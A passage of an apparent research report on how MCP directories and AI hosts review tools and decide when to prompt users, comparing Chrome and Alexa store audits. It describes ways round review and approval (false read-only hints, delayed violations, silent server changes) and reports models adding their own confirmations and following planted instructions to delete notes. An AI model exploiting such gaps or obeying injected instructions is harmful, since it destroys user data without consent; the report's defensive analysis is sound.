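Two studies measured changes in the official registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* followed 19,099 servers through 120 snapshots over 88.6 days. Only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions, while 24.8% changed some part of the wider record, often as part of a routine version update. Kraishan studied the version histories of 21,643 servers. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or remote address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent,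 meaning the server kept the same identifiers while its description or destination changed.

Kraishan found that 36.4% of servers with several versions had changed their descriptions, but most servers had published only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, about 15% had changed their descriptions, which is closer to the other study's 8.6%. The remaining gap may be because Kraishan's histories went back as far as eleven months, while the other study covered less than three.

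Early reviews go out of date especially quickly. Kraishan found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* also found that new servers changed most often. In one group followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth week.

The most active 5% of servers account for about 61% of changes, but a directory that saved work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often would miss most rewritten descriptions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* found that rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the existing servers that later rewrote their descriptions. The share fell to about 10% when new servers were included, because a new server has no change history to rank.

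The study recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue. About 39 descriptions changed each day, so rechecking those would take little work. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day, which is practical for software but not for a small team of people. OpenAI's daily comparison applies much the same idea to tool definitions. The study's author runs a commercial scanner and found the same problem there, with 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts applying to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had been reading old data.

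Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity warning from an automated scanner. This could help a directory choose what to inspect, but it doesn't show that silent changes cause security problems, because poorly managed projects may have more of both. Only 56% of the warnings Kraishan checked by hand were correct.

Neither study measured how tool definitions changed between versions, because the registry keeps no history of them. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool declarations from servers' source code, but scanned them for hidden instructions instead of comparing versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools in successive versions of MCP servers and found that, by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Some modified tools may do the same thing as before, since a reworded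 description counts as a modification. But the 32.5% figure suggests that a directory that reviews tools only once will soon list many whose current definitions it hasn't checked.

Detecting a change in a tool's behaviour requires calling the tool again. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 59 live tools and repeated them after 24 hours and 22 days. Four tools gave answers after 24 hours that differed by more than their normal variation, and the same four differed after 22 days. One of them was a weather forecast, whose answers should change with the weather, so a real difference in output doesn't prove that anyone altered the tool. Reinstalling some servers at the same version numbers changed the behaviour of three more tools, including two that work with files, so a directory can't assume that an unchanged version number means unchanged behaviour.

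The researchers called only read-only tools to avoid damaging anything. A similar test of delete_note would need an account with notes that nobody wants to keep. A directory could use the developer's test account, but outside researchers would usually have to set up their own account for each service they wanted to check.

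## How browser-extension and voice-skill stores chose what to audit

Google's Chrome Web Store distributes extensions, which add features such as ad blocking to the Chrome browser. What a developer declares about an extension can lead to a review by a person, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises for a destructive hint. In Amazon's store for its voice assistant, Alexa, developers stated whether their voice apps were for children and whether they collected personal data, and their answers helped determine which rules applied. Researchers have measured how well both systems worked, in Amazon's case by submitting apps that broke the rules.

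### Permissions and closer review

Every Chrome extension includes a manifest, a file in which the developer lists the permissions the extension needs. Some permissions give access to a browser feature, such as bookmarks or downloads. Others, called host permissions, name the websites the extension can work on. An extension that clips passages from web pages into a notes app could request access to a single news site, or use the pattern `<all_urls>` to reach every site the user visits.

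According to Google's *Check on your review status*, software checks every Chrome extension, and some, especially those that request sensitive permissions, also need a manual review. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* explains that an extension with access to all sites could collect a user's browsing history, steal passwords or copy data from banking pages. Reviewers must verify that an extension needs each permission it requests and uses it appropriately. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks.

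Reviewers may also look more closely at new developers, new extensions and large code changes. Google puts every submission through the same system, however many users the extension has. Reviewers could therefore examine the clipping extension closely before anyone has installed it. Anthropic, by contrast, selects connectors for Verified review by their usefulness.

Chromium Blog (2018) announced the additional review for powerful permissions in October 2018, together with a ban on obfuscated code, which developers have deliberately made hard to read. Reviewers can use the permissions to see what an extension could access, then read the code to check what it does with that access.

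### Updates that ask for more

Users also have to approve some permissions. If an update adds one that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. But Chrome doesn't ask again if the user has already accepted a broader permission, as Oliver Dunk explained in a reply to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, a thread on the Chromium extensions mailing list. If the clipping extension could already work on all sites, for example, its developer could add a bank's website without causing a prompt.

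Developers therefore have reasons to request both narrow and broad access. A narrow request is likely to get through review faster, but adding a site later may disable the extension for existing users. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, believed that an update had requested no new access and worried that a small bug fix could disable the extension for thousands of people. Dunk pointed out that the release had added `http://localhost:3000/*`, an address on the user's own computer. A developer could avoid such surprises by requesting access to all sites at the start and accepting one slow review.

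### Permissions as a guide to harmful extensions

A store that examines extensions with powerful permissions first will probably examine many popular ones. *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) found that popular Chrome extensions request more permissions, according to *Is this App Safe?* (2018). This may be because they have more features. *Is this App Safe?* itself counted an average of about one dangerous permission per Chrome extension and a maximum of five. A store that had a person review every extension with a dangerous permission could therefore have to review much of its catalogue.

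Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested whether permissions limit the damage from honest mistakes. In June 2011 they took the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones, tried each one, read its code and built attacks to confirm the weaknesses they found. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. Popularity did not indicate safety, since 22 of the 40 were in the popular group.

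In 27 extensions, the vulnerability was in the core, which holds the extension's permissions. Without a permission system, an attacker could have used all of the browser's privileges through any of them. Because the system limited what each extension could do, only 12 gave access to the most serious permissions, such as control over pages on all websites. Another eight exposed private data or specific sensitive sites, three exposed minor permissions, and four exposed none.

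However, permissions didn't help predict which extensions had these vulnerabilities. The 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, though the difference was not statistically significant. Carlini and colleagues had expected careless developers to request too many permissions. On their evidence, reviewers can use permissions to judge how much harm a vulnerability could do, but not to predict which extensions have one.

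Deliberately harmful extensions tend to request more permissions than harmless ones. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) compared 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023 with 226,762 that had no known problems. The median malware extension requested four permissions for browser features, while the median harmless one requested one. A quarter of the malware extensions also listed at least 198 web addresses or address patterns.

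The broadest host permissions were common among harmless extensions, but not among those with malware, which often listed many separate Google domains instead. Hsu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have avoided `<all_urls>` because it leads to an in-depth review. If so, the rule caused them to give up some access, but they also learned from it how to avoid attention. The evidence is weak because large groups of near-identical extensions skew the figures. One group of 1,130 accounted for many of the Google domain lists.

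A lot of malware also stayed in the store despite closer review. Malware extensions remained there for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, since an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But extensions in Chrome's older format could download outside code, so some may have become harmful after their last update, which would make the figure too high for them. The store had no comparison group without permission-based review, so we can't tell from this average how much longer malware would have stayed without it.

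The study also suggests that subject categories would be a poor way to choose extensions for review. The Productivity category held 41% of the catalogue, including translation tools, personal dashboards and PDF generators. Comparing code would have been more useful. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical background script, yet Google removed three of them for policy violations on separate dates between January and March 2023. If reviewers had searched for copies after the first removal, they could have examined the other eight immediately.

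### The end of a badge

Chrome's store has also used a "Featured" badge to mark high-quality extensions, and many developers felt they needed it to attract users. In August, Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that Google would discontinue the badge later in the year because higher standards for all extensions had made it less informative. Google now encourages developers to focus on user ratings as the strongest signal of quality.

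Ratings may be worse than the badge at warning users about malware. Among rated extensions, Hsu and colleagues found a median rating of 5 out of 5 for harmless ones and 4.997 for those with malware. More than half of the malware extensions had no rating at all. Google's new rating gives more weight to recent reviews, which could help when an extension turns harmful after an update, but only if users notice the change and report it.

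Google announced the change while it was short of reviewers' time. In April, Benz (2026) told developers in *PSA* that a surge of new extensions was delaying reviews. The August changes included automatic installation tests before submission and a default limit of two extensions per publisher. Publishers can get a higher limit based partly on the quality and use of their existing extensions.

A limit per publisher makes sense because harmful extensions often come from the same publishers. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each published more than 100 malware extensions. An agent directory could likewise limit how many servers a new publisher may list, which would reduce reviewers' work without relying on labels. But a publisher could open more accounts, so the limit would depend on good identity checks.

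### Children, health and Alexa's rules

Amazon calls Alexa's third-party voice apps "skills", a word AI companies now use for something else. A developer who submitted a voice app chose a category and stated on a privacy and compliance form whether the app collected personal information and whether it was for children under 13. Amazon then certified or rejected the app.

Developers who ticked the box to say their app was for children had to follow extra rules, including limits on collecting data. According to Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, users also had to enable these apps through Alexa's phone app, on the assumption that the phone belonged to a parent. But Amazon asked for a parent's consent only once per account, so approval of one children's app covered all the others.

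Other requirements depended on an app's permissions rather than its category. Amazon required a privacy policy if an app asked for stored personal data, such as a phone number, but not just because the app was for children. Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 different voice apps from seven national stores in January 2020. In the US store, only 13.6% of children's apps linked to a privacy policy, compared with 42.2% of health and fitness apps and 28.5% of all apps.

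### Submitting apps that broke the rules

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested whether certification enforced these rules. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted 234 voice apps to Amazon and 381 to Google's store for Google Assistant. Each app broke a known policy, for example by advertising to children or asking for personal data without a privacy policy. Most were simply designed, so the violation was easy to find. The researchers removed the offending content after certification, and usage data showed that it had reached no real users.

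| Store | General apps certified | Children's apps certified |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa | 115 of 115 | 119 of 119 |
| Google Assistant | 104 of 201 (52%) | 44 of 180 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the researchers' 234 apps on the first attempt. For most of the others, the researchers added a counter that delayed the violation until a later session, such as the fifth. Reviewers usually listened to fewer than three responses, so they were unlikely to hear it. Google rejected many apps even when they used the counter.

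Cheng and colleagues came close to testing the category label alone. They took the apps that broke general content rules and resubmitted them as children's apps. At Amazon, the category made no difference to the final result. Google certified a smaller share of the children's apps, which suggests a stricter review. However, the children's group also included apps that broke rules specific to children, so the category may not explain the whole gap.

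The compliance form had a clearer effect. When the researchers varied their answers, Amazon rejected apps if they admitted a violation on the form and was very likely to certify them if they denied one. One children's app asked for a child's full name, although the researchers had denied on its form that it collected personal information. Their database contained full names that Amazon's testers, human or automated, had entered during the review. Amazon still certified the app, so a false label on the form could outweigh evidence from the review itself.

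Users expected more from certification. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, 71% of 101 Alexa users definitely or probably trusted Amazon to detect inappropriate content, and 90% of 102 Google Assistant users said the same of Google. Amazon told the researchers that it had added further checks, so the results describe the store as it was in 2019 and 2020.

### Code that reviewers can't see

Voice apps are a closer precedent for remote agent tools than browser extensions are, because a voice app's code runs on a server that the developer controls. An extension's code comes in a package that reviewers can read, and Chrome's current extension format requires all of the code to be in that package. Amazon checked a voice app again if the developer changed the phrases it could recognise, but not if the developer changed only the code on the server. OpenAI's daily scan of tool definitions likewise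 doesn't detect changes made only to a tool's server code.

Lentzsch and colleagues built a travel-planning app that could recognise a phone number, but they didn't use that ability until Amazon had approved the app. They then changed the program on their server so that it asked for the user's number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. The change didn't trigger a new review.

Amazon's reviewers could have asked why the app needed to recognise a phone number, much as Google's reviewers ask whether an extension needs each permission. Agent directories could review a tool's inputs the same way. If list_notes accepted a password or a long free-text field called "context", a reviewer could ask the developer to remove that input before it received any private data. This wouldn't detect every change on the server, but it would limit what data a changed server could request from the agent.

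### A permission that restricts and a hint that doesn't

Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome uses permissions to decide which capabilities an extension gets. An extension that lacks a necessary permission doesn't fully work. MCP's hints, by contrast, restrict nothing. Alexa's permissions were weaker than Chrome's, because they controlled access to data that Amazon had stored but didn't stop an app from asking for the same data aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues found 166 US apps that did this, 99 of them without a privacy policy.

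| Declaration | What happens if the developer declares too little |
|---|---|
| Chrome permission | The browser withholds the capability |
| Alexa data permission | Amazon withholds its stored data, but the app can ask the user for it |
| MCP hint | The tool works as before |

Hsu and colleagues found a harmless extension called G-Eye that had the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet. G-Eye lacked two of the wallet's permissions, so permission enforcement kept the malicious part from running.

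Google can therefore use permissions to choose which extensions to review without trusting the developer. A developer can avoid attention by requesting fewer permissions, but the extension can then do less. A false hint doesn't limit what a tool can do, so an agent directory could get the same advantage only from a restriction outside the server's control. For example, the notes service could give the server a read-only login, and the directory could review any server that requested more access.

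Even an enforced permission covers only part of what a behaviour label is meant to describe. An ad blocker and a password thief may both need access to every website. The permission shows that either could read a banking page, but reviewers have to examine the code to tell which one would misuse that access.

A host would also need to change Chrome's update rule before applying it to hints. Chrome asks the user again when an extension requests wider permissions, because only wider permissions let it do more. With hints, a change that makes a tool look safer can be the more dangerous one. A host that copied Chrome's rule directly would interrupt the user when an honest developer corrected delete_note from read-only to destructive, but not when a dishonest developer changed it from destructive to read-only.

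## How assistants turn a label into an approval prompt

The effect of MCP's hints, unlike that of Chrome's permissions, depends on each host's own approval rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have written different rules, so the same tool can run without a prompt in one host and trigger one in another.

To compare them, suppose the notes server's developer labels list_notes as read-only, create_note as additive and delete_note as destructive, and sets openWorldHint to false on all three, as OpenAI's plugin guidelines allow.

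### Claude's rule and ChatGPT's menu

According to Anthropic, Claude can run a connector's read-only tools without confirmation for each call, but always asks the user before running a destructive tool. For example, it can list the user's notes without asking, but has to ask before deleting one. The rule doesn't cover create_note, which is neither read-only nor destructive. It also doesn't cover unlabelled tools, which Anthropic's directory rejects but a user can still add through a custom connector.

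In ChatGPT, the rule depends on a menu. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads from an app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions without asking. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
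- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT carries out every supported action without further prompts.

People with eligible personal accounts can choose any of the first three as a default for all their apps, and administrators can do the same for a workspace. "Allow all actions" is not in the standard menus for these defaults, but it may be available for a single app or connected account. Members of a managed workspace may have no menu and see only the prompts that the workspace's policy requires.

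The second option relies most directly on a label. In ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets people connect their own servers, OpenAI respects the readOnlyHint label and treats any tool without it as a write action. An unlabelled list_notes tool would therefore need approval.

The third option depends more on the action. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review include sending a message, making a purchase, sharing health information, and creating, editing or deleting a record. Since create_note creates a record, the user may still get a prompt despite its additive label. OpenAI also tells people testing their own servers that confirmation depends on app permissions and "the action's context", so one call to a tool could trigger a prompt while another call to the same tool does not.

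ChatGPT hasn't always followed the read-only hint. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that ChatGPT asked for approval before every call and showed a "write" badge in the details, even though readOnlyHint was set to true and the destructive and open-world hints were set to false. A second user reported the same behaviour. An outdated copy of the tool list is one possible cause, because administrators have to refresh the list for custom apps they have already published.

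### VS Code's two harnesses

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the effect of a hint depends on the harness, the software that runs the agent's session. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, in the older Local harness, readOnlyHint affects whether the user must confirm a call before it runs. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the approval code of 41 open-source hosts and agent toolkits and found that VS Code skipped the prompt for tools marked read-only and for servers running in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

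The Local harness also uses openWorldHint, which helps decide whether the user must confirm a tool's result. A web search tool could therefore run without a prompt but have its results held back for the user to check, which offers some protection against text written to mislead the model.

Microsoft has deprecated VS Code's Local harness and will remove it in February 2027. It warns developers not to assume that readOnlyHint bypasses approval in the replacement, the Copilot harness, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". The Copilot harness may still use the hint, but developers can no longer rely on it to skip approval.

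According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, the Copilot harness instead relies on the session's permission level, decisions by the underlying software and the user's saved approvals. *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels. Under "Manual permissions", the default, the user must confirm any action that isn't automatically approved. "Assisted permissions" has a language model assess each call first, and "Allow all" removes the prompts.

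VS Code doesn't need a developer's label for terminal commands. By default, it runs common read-only commands automatically and requires approval for risky ones such as rm, which deletes files. It can do this because the host can inspect the command itself, not just a tool's definition and arguments.

### Codex CLI's combination of hints

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, has the most detailed rule. Yao and colleagues found that by default it combines three hints, in effect as follows:

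1. If the tool is marked destructive, ask.
2. If it is marked read-only, run it.
3. If it is marked both non-destructive and closed-world, run it.
4. Otherwise, ask.

Codex CLI stops delete_note at the first step, runs list_notes at the second and runs create_note at the third. It runs create_note without a prompt only because the developer set openWorldHint to false. Codex would have shown a prompt if the developer had left that hint out, or had followed Outreach in treating any company's backend as an open world. Developers disagree over whether a private account is an open world, and here that choice determines whether the user sees a prompt.

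Yao and colleagues tested the rule on their own server, which had a delete_note tool. Codex CLI showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog left the note in place. When they ran Codex without an interactive user, it refused the call because nobody could approve it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that the destructive hint takes priority over a read-only hint on the same tool. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, sees this as a way to stop a tool labeled as both from avoiding the prompt. The rule is more useful against mistakes, because a developer trying to avoid the prompt would leave out the destructive hint.

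Codex used to treat missing hints differently. *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*, a change to its source code, gave destructive hints priority. But Codex still asked for approval only if a tool was explicitly marked as destructive, or as both not read-only and open-world. An unlabelled delete_note met neither condition, so Codex would have run it without a prompt. Vaughan's table of modes from July 2026 still lists unlabelled tools as running by default. Either OpenAI changed the rule before Yao and colleagues traced it, or the table was out of date.

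That July, OpenAI added a stricter "writes" mode for apps and connectors. As Vaughan describes it, only tools marked read-only run without approval in this mode, so create_note triggers a prompt even with an additive label. The user must also approve each write separately, whereas in the default mode one approval can cover later calls to the same tool in that session.

### The notes server under each rule

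The table shows what happens to each tool before anyone has saved an approval or set a stricter policy. The last column shows what happens to all three tools when their hints are removed.

| Host and setting | list_notes | create_note | delete_note | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Can run | Not stated | Asks | Not stated |
| ChatGPT, always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| ChatGPT, allow read actions | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
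| ChatGPT, allow low-risk actions | Probably runs | Depends on assessed risk | Probably asks or refuses | Depends on assessed risk |
| ChatGPT, allow all actions | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| VS Code, Local harness | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| VS Code, Copilot harness, manual | Asks unless approved automatically | Asks unless approved automatically | Asks unless approved automatically | Asks unless approved automatically |
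| Codex CLI, default | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI, writes mode | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Wherever a rule clearly depends on hints, labelling list_notes honestly brings a benefit, but labelling delete_note honestly does not. In Codex CLI's default mode, labelling create_note honestly also brings a benefit.

A false label matters more. If the developer marked delete_note as read-only and non-destructive, the documented rules would let it run without a prompt in ChatGPT with read actions allowed, in VS Code's Local harness and in both Codex modes. Claude's rule would also permit it. In these settings, the label determines whether a person reviews the deletion, unless something else overrides it.

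### Saved approvals

The user's own earlier choices are the most common kind of override. ChatGPT's approval card may include an "Always allow" button, which approves later supported actions. OpenAI limits the button to personal accounts the user has explicitly connected and omits it for actions that need additional safety review. A user can also click "Allow low-risk actions" on the card, which approves the current action and future low-risk ones on the same connected account.

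VS Code lets the user approve individual MCP tools or trust every tool from a server. A user tired of prompts for list_notes could trust the whole notes server and so approve delete_note without seeing a prompt for it. To prevent this, the user can mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, and VS Code then removes the automatic approval option from its prompt.

GitHub's Copilot CLI uses the same underlying software as VS Code's Copilot harness. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that when a user chooses "don't ask again" in the CLI, the approval is saved for the current code repository, or for the current folder if the user isn't in a repository. Users can also write rules for single tools, for example to allow create_note and deny delete_note. A deny rule takes precedence even if the user has approved the tool before or has started the program with every tool allowed.

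Codex has similar settings. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* lists three approval modes, "auto", "prompt" and "approve". The user can set a mode for a whole server and override it for individual tools. The labels affect approval only in "auto". OpenAI's *Auto-review* also describes MCP calls as needing approval because of their annotations or the configured mode.

### What administrators can change

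On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the choice. Anthropic suggests, for example, letting Claude search email but not send it. On Enterprise plans, a member's custom role can have its own limit, and Claude applies the stricter setting.

An owner can also apply one setting to a whole group, such as read-only tools or write and delete tools. This saves time, but the decision may then depend on the developer's label again. If Claude forms these groups from annotations, as Anthropic's submission portal does, a delete_note tool falsely labelled read-only would appear in the read-only group, and an owner who always allowed that group would also allow the deletion.

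Anthropic states that destructive tools always prompt, but the settings let an owner choose "Always allow" for the write and delete group. Anthropic doesn't explain this conflict, but "always" probably describes Claude's behaviour before anyone changes the settings. "Needs approval" doesn't guarantee human review either. Hartherz notes in *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, that Claude's Auto Mode allows tools with that setting.

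ChatGPT treats which actions an app has separately from when it must ask for approval. Administrators can switch supported read and write actions on or off, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. They can also enable all actions that a developer adds later, only the read actions, or none. These controls aren't available for every app.

Labels may also matter under the read-only choice for new actions. Suppose the notes developer adds a tool called export_notes. If ChatGPT counts it as a read action, the tool becomes available without an administrator's review, whereas a write action stays off until an administrator enables it. OpenAI doesn't state how ChatGPT sorts actions here, but if it uses readOnlyHint, as in developer mode, the developer's label determines whether an administrator reviews the new tool.

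In VS Code, an organisation can require manual approval for particular tools and disable permission levels such as "Allow all". Across these products, a restriction generally overrides a user's more permissive choice. An administrator can therefore protect against a false label on delete_note, but only if they know what the tool does or distrust labels in general.

### Rules based on websites

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, clicks and types on web pages, so it often has no tool annotation to consult. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* instead describes rules based on the website and the type of action. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work on those sites without asking about each step, but it needs permission to visit any others.

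On some websites, Claude requires approval for every action. The user can allow one action, decline it, or always allow actions on that site. Even with ongoing permission, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Anthropic doesn't list these websites in the guide or explain how it chose them. Organisations can add their own lists of permitted and blocked sites.

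The extension also prohibits some actions entirely, including purchases and permanent deletions. The rule for deleting a note can therefore depend on how Claude reaches it. If the user's notes are available through both the notes server and a website, Claude can permanently delete a note through the connector after the user approves the call. In the browser, the ban would presumably apply, and the user couldn't approve an exception.

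### Where categories and review tiers come in

None of the published approval rules depends on a listing's subject category or review tier. Claude's users can browse connectors by category, but moving the notes server from Productivity to Finance wouldn't change any outcome in the table. Adding a Verified label wouldn't change any either, because Anthropic runs a connector's tools the same way in both tiers. OpenAI warns administrators that it hasn't verified custom apps, but it doesn't describe stricter prompts for them.

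Subject matter can still affect a prompt in other ways. ChatGPT may check an action more closely if it shares financial or health information, whatever the app's category. Claude in Chrome's rules for particular websites could also reflect the sites' subjects, though Anthropic hasn't said so. An administrator may choose "Always ask" for a finance app because of its category, but the host doesn't use the category when it applies that setting.

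### GitHub's read-only mode

A label can also remove a tool before anyone is asked to approve its use. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, has a read-only mode that offers the model only tools marked as read-only. If the notes server had such a mode, the model wouldn't be offered delete_note and so couldn't propose calling it.

In March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reported that about 17% of users had enabled GitHub's mode. They considered it the closest existing equivalent to letting users filter tools by annotation, which no MCP client then offered. Filtering works well in this case because GitHub labels the tools on its own server and doesn't have to trust anyone else's labels. The maintainers also reported that no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, although ChatGPT showed users a similar "write" badge.

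## How often a label changes what happens

Labels have some influence over approval in Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code and Codex CLI. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured how common this is, using 1,000 code repositories for servers in the official MCP registry and 41 open-source hosts. They found that most of the hosts run a destructive tool without asking anyone, whatever its label. On those hosts, the user can refuse only if the server requests confirmation, which very few servers do.

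### How a server can ask the user

A server can send the user a question through the host, using an MCP message called elicitation. Suppose the model calls delete_note with a note's identifier. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, the server can return a question instead of a result. The host shows the question to the user, who can accept, decline or dismiss it, and then sends the call again with the answer. The server's question can be more informative than the host's own prompt because the server can look up the note's title, while the host may show only the identifier.

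Elicitation works only if the host supports it. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires a host to declare its support with every request, and requires servers to handle cases where a host fails to process the question. The specification doesn't specify whether the server should then delete the note or refuse.

Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools by what the server does by default before it carries out a call. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This is broader than MCP's definition, which probably doesn't cover sending an email.

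| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive hint | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive hint | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if the host allows it, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). For the 20% with a destructive hint, the developer has labelled the tool honestly and left confirmation to the host.

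A confirmation that the model can supply doesn't involve the user either. For example, a server might refuse to delete a note unless the call includes `confirm=true`, which the model can add itself. When the researchers tried such a server with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model included the confirmation in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it.

To get these estimates, Yao and colleagues took the registry's 200 most-starred suitable repositories and 800 others at random. A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models classified 366 of the flagged tools based on their code, with a third model used where the two disagreed, and 269 were classified as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the 366 and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. They disagreed about whether a tool was destructive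 in five of the 56 cases they were sure about. In all five, the models had been too strict, for example by classifying a tool that renames a project as destructive.

In 40 repositories that the researchers searched more fully, the program had missed 265 of 319 destructive tools, and none of those 265 required an answer from a person. Adding them to the estimate cut the share of tools with a confirmation the model can supply from 28% to 8.9%. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on a small audit, though it stays between 87% and 91% if any one of the repositories with missed tools is left out. The share with a destructive hint is much less certain, with an interval from about 6% to 44%.

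### When the host can't pass on the question

Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned elicitation. Yao and colleagues read all 36 and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question to the user, 100 of these tools accept a confirmation from the model instead, 30 go ahead without one, and 38 block the action. In such hosts, 130 of the 168 tools can therefore take a destructive action without a person's answer.

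Couchbase, a database company, lets whoever runs its server list the tools that need confirmation, and none do by default. According to Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls*, a listed tool runs without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation, the feature that lets the server ask the user. Even if the host does support it, the model may still be able to delete documents without confirmation by using a general query tool that isn't on the list.

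Harness makes software for building and releasing code. According to its *Approvals and safety* page, its server normally asks for confirmation before it creates, updates, deletes or executes anything. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server blocks deletions but lets the other three proceed. This resembles the distinction between destructive and additive tools, except that the server enforces it instead of relying on the host to act on a hint. However, updates can also overwrite data, and the server allows them without confirmation on these hosts. Harness begins the page by promising to stop any operation it can't get confirmation for, but the server does this only for deletions.

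Support for elicitation varies even between one company's products. modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Clients*, an unofficial comparison from October 2026, found that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code described support for elicitation, but only in interactive terminal sessions. Harness lists Anthropic's Claude Desktop as not supporting it yet. The comparison also found documented support in Cursor and VS Code, but not in Zed or Gemini CLI.

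Developers who build their own agents often have to add support for elicitation themselves. Cloudflare (2026) said in a July changelog that an agent built with its software declares support only if the developer has written code to handle the server's questions. Otherwise, the server uses its fallback. A developer who never thinks about elicitation may therefore unknowingly let a server like Couchbase's run its tools without confirmation.

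### What 41 hosts do by default

The hosts Yao and colleagues examined included 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat apps, and 16 toolkits that developers use to build agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent from a different company traced 20 of the hosts and got the same result for each.

| Before an ordinary tool call | Applications | Toolkits |
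|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's hints (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 |
| Has a language model judge the call (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

The applications without an approval step include Cline, Goose, LibreChat and Open WebUI. A toolkit's maintainers may expect each developer to decide when to ask for approval, so the figures for toolkits are less worrying than they look. Seven of the 16 toolkits have an approval option that is off by default, and five others let developers add their own check before a call. But an agent built by following the basic instructions for any of the 16 deletes notes without asking.

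On 39 of the 41 hosts, a destructive hint changed nothing on the path the researchers examined. These hosts either asked the user regardless of the hint or didn't ask at all. The exceptions were Codex CLI and Qwen Code, where the model that judges each call may take the hint into account.

A read-only hint has slightly more effect. Changing delete_note's label from destructive to read-only would remove the prompt in two of the 25 applications (8%), VS Code and Codex CLI, and possibly in Qwen Code. That share may soon shrink because Microsoft is retiring VS Code's Local harness.

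The researchers repeated their live test of Codex CLI on other hosts. The coding agent opencode and four toolkits deleted the note as requested without an approval prompt, although the tool had a destructive hint. In further tests through the four toolkits, four of five low-cost models also followed planted instructions to delete a note the user hadn't mentioned, in 479 of 960 runs.

### An approval step that exists and one that runs

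*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers a much larger group of hosts, 1,723 GitHub applications with at least ten stars each. A language model classified their code. It could determine whether 1,714 of them had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it, and 638 (37.2%) did.

Nine of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications (36%) had an approval step of some kind, including Qwen Code's model. This seems to match Majeed and colleagues' result, but the two studies counted different things. Majeed and colleagues counted any application whose code contained an approval step, while Yao and colleagues counted only those where the step applied to an ordinary call under the default settings. An application that ships with approval switched off would count only in Majeed and colleagues' study.

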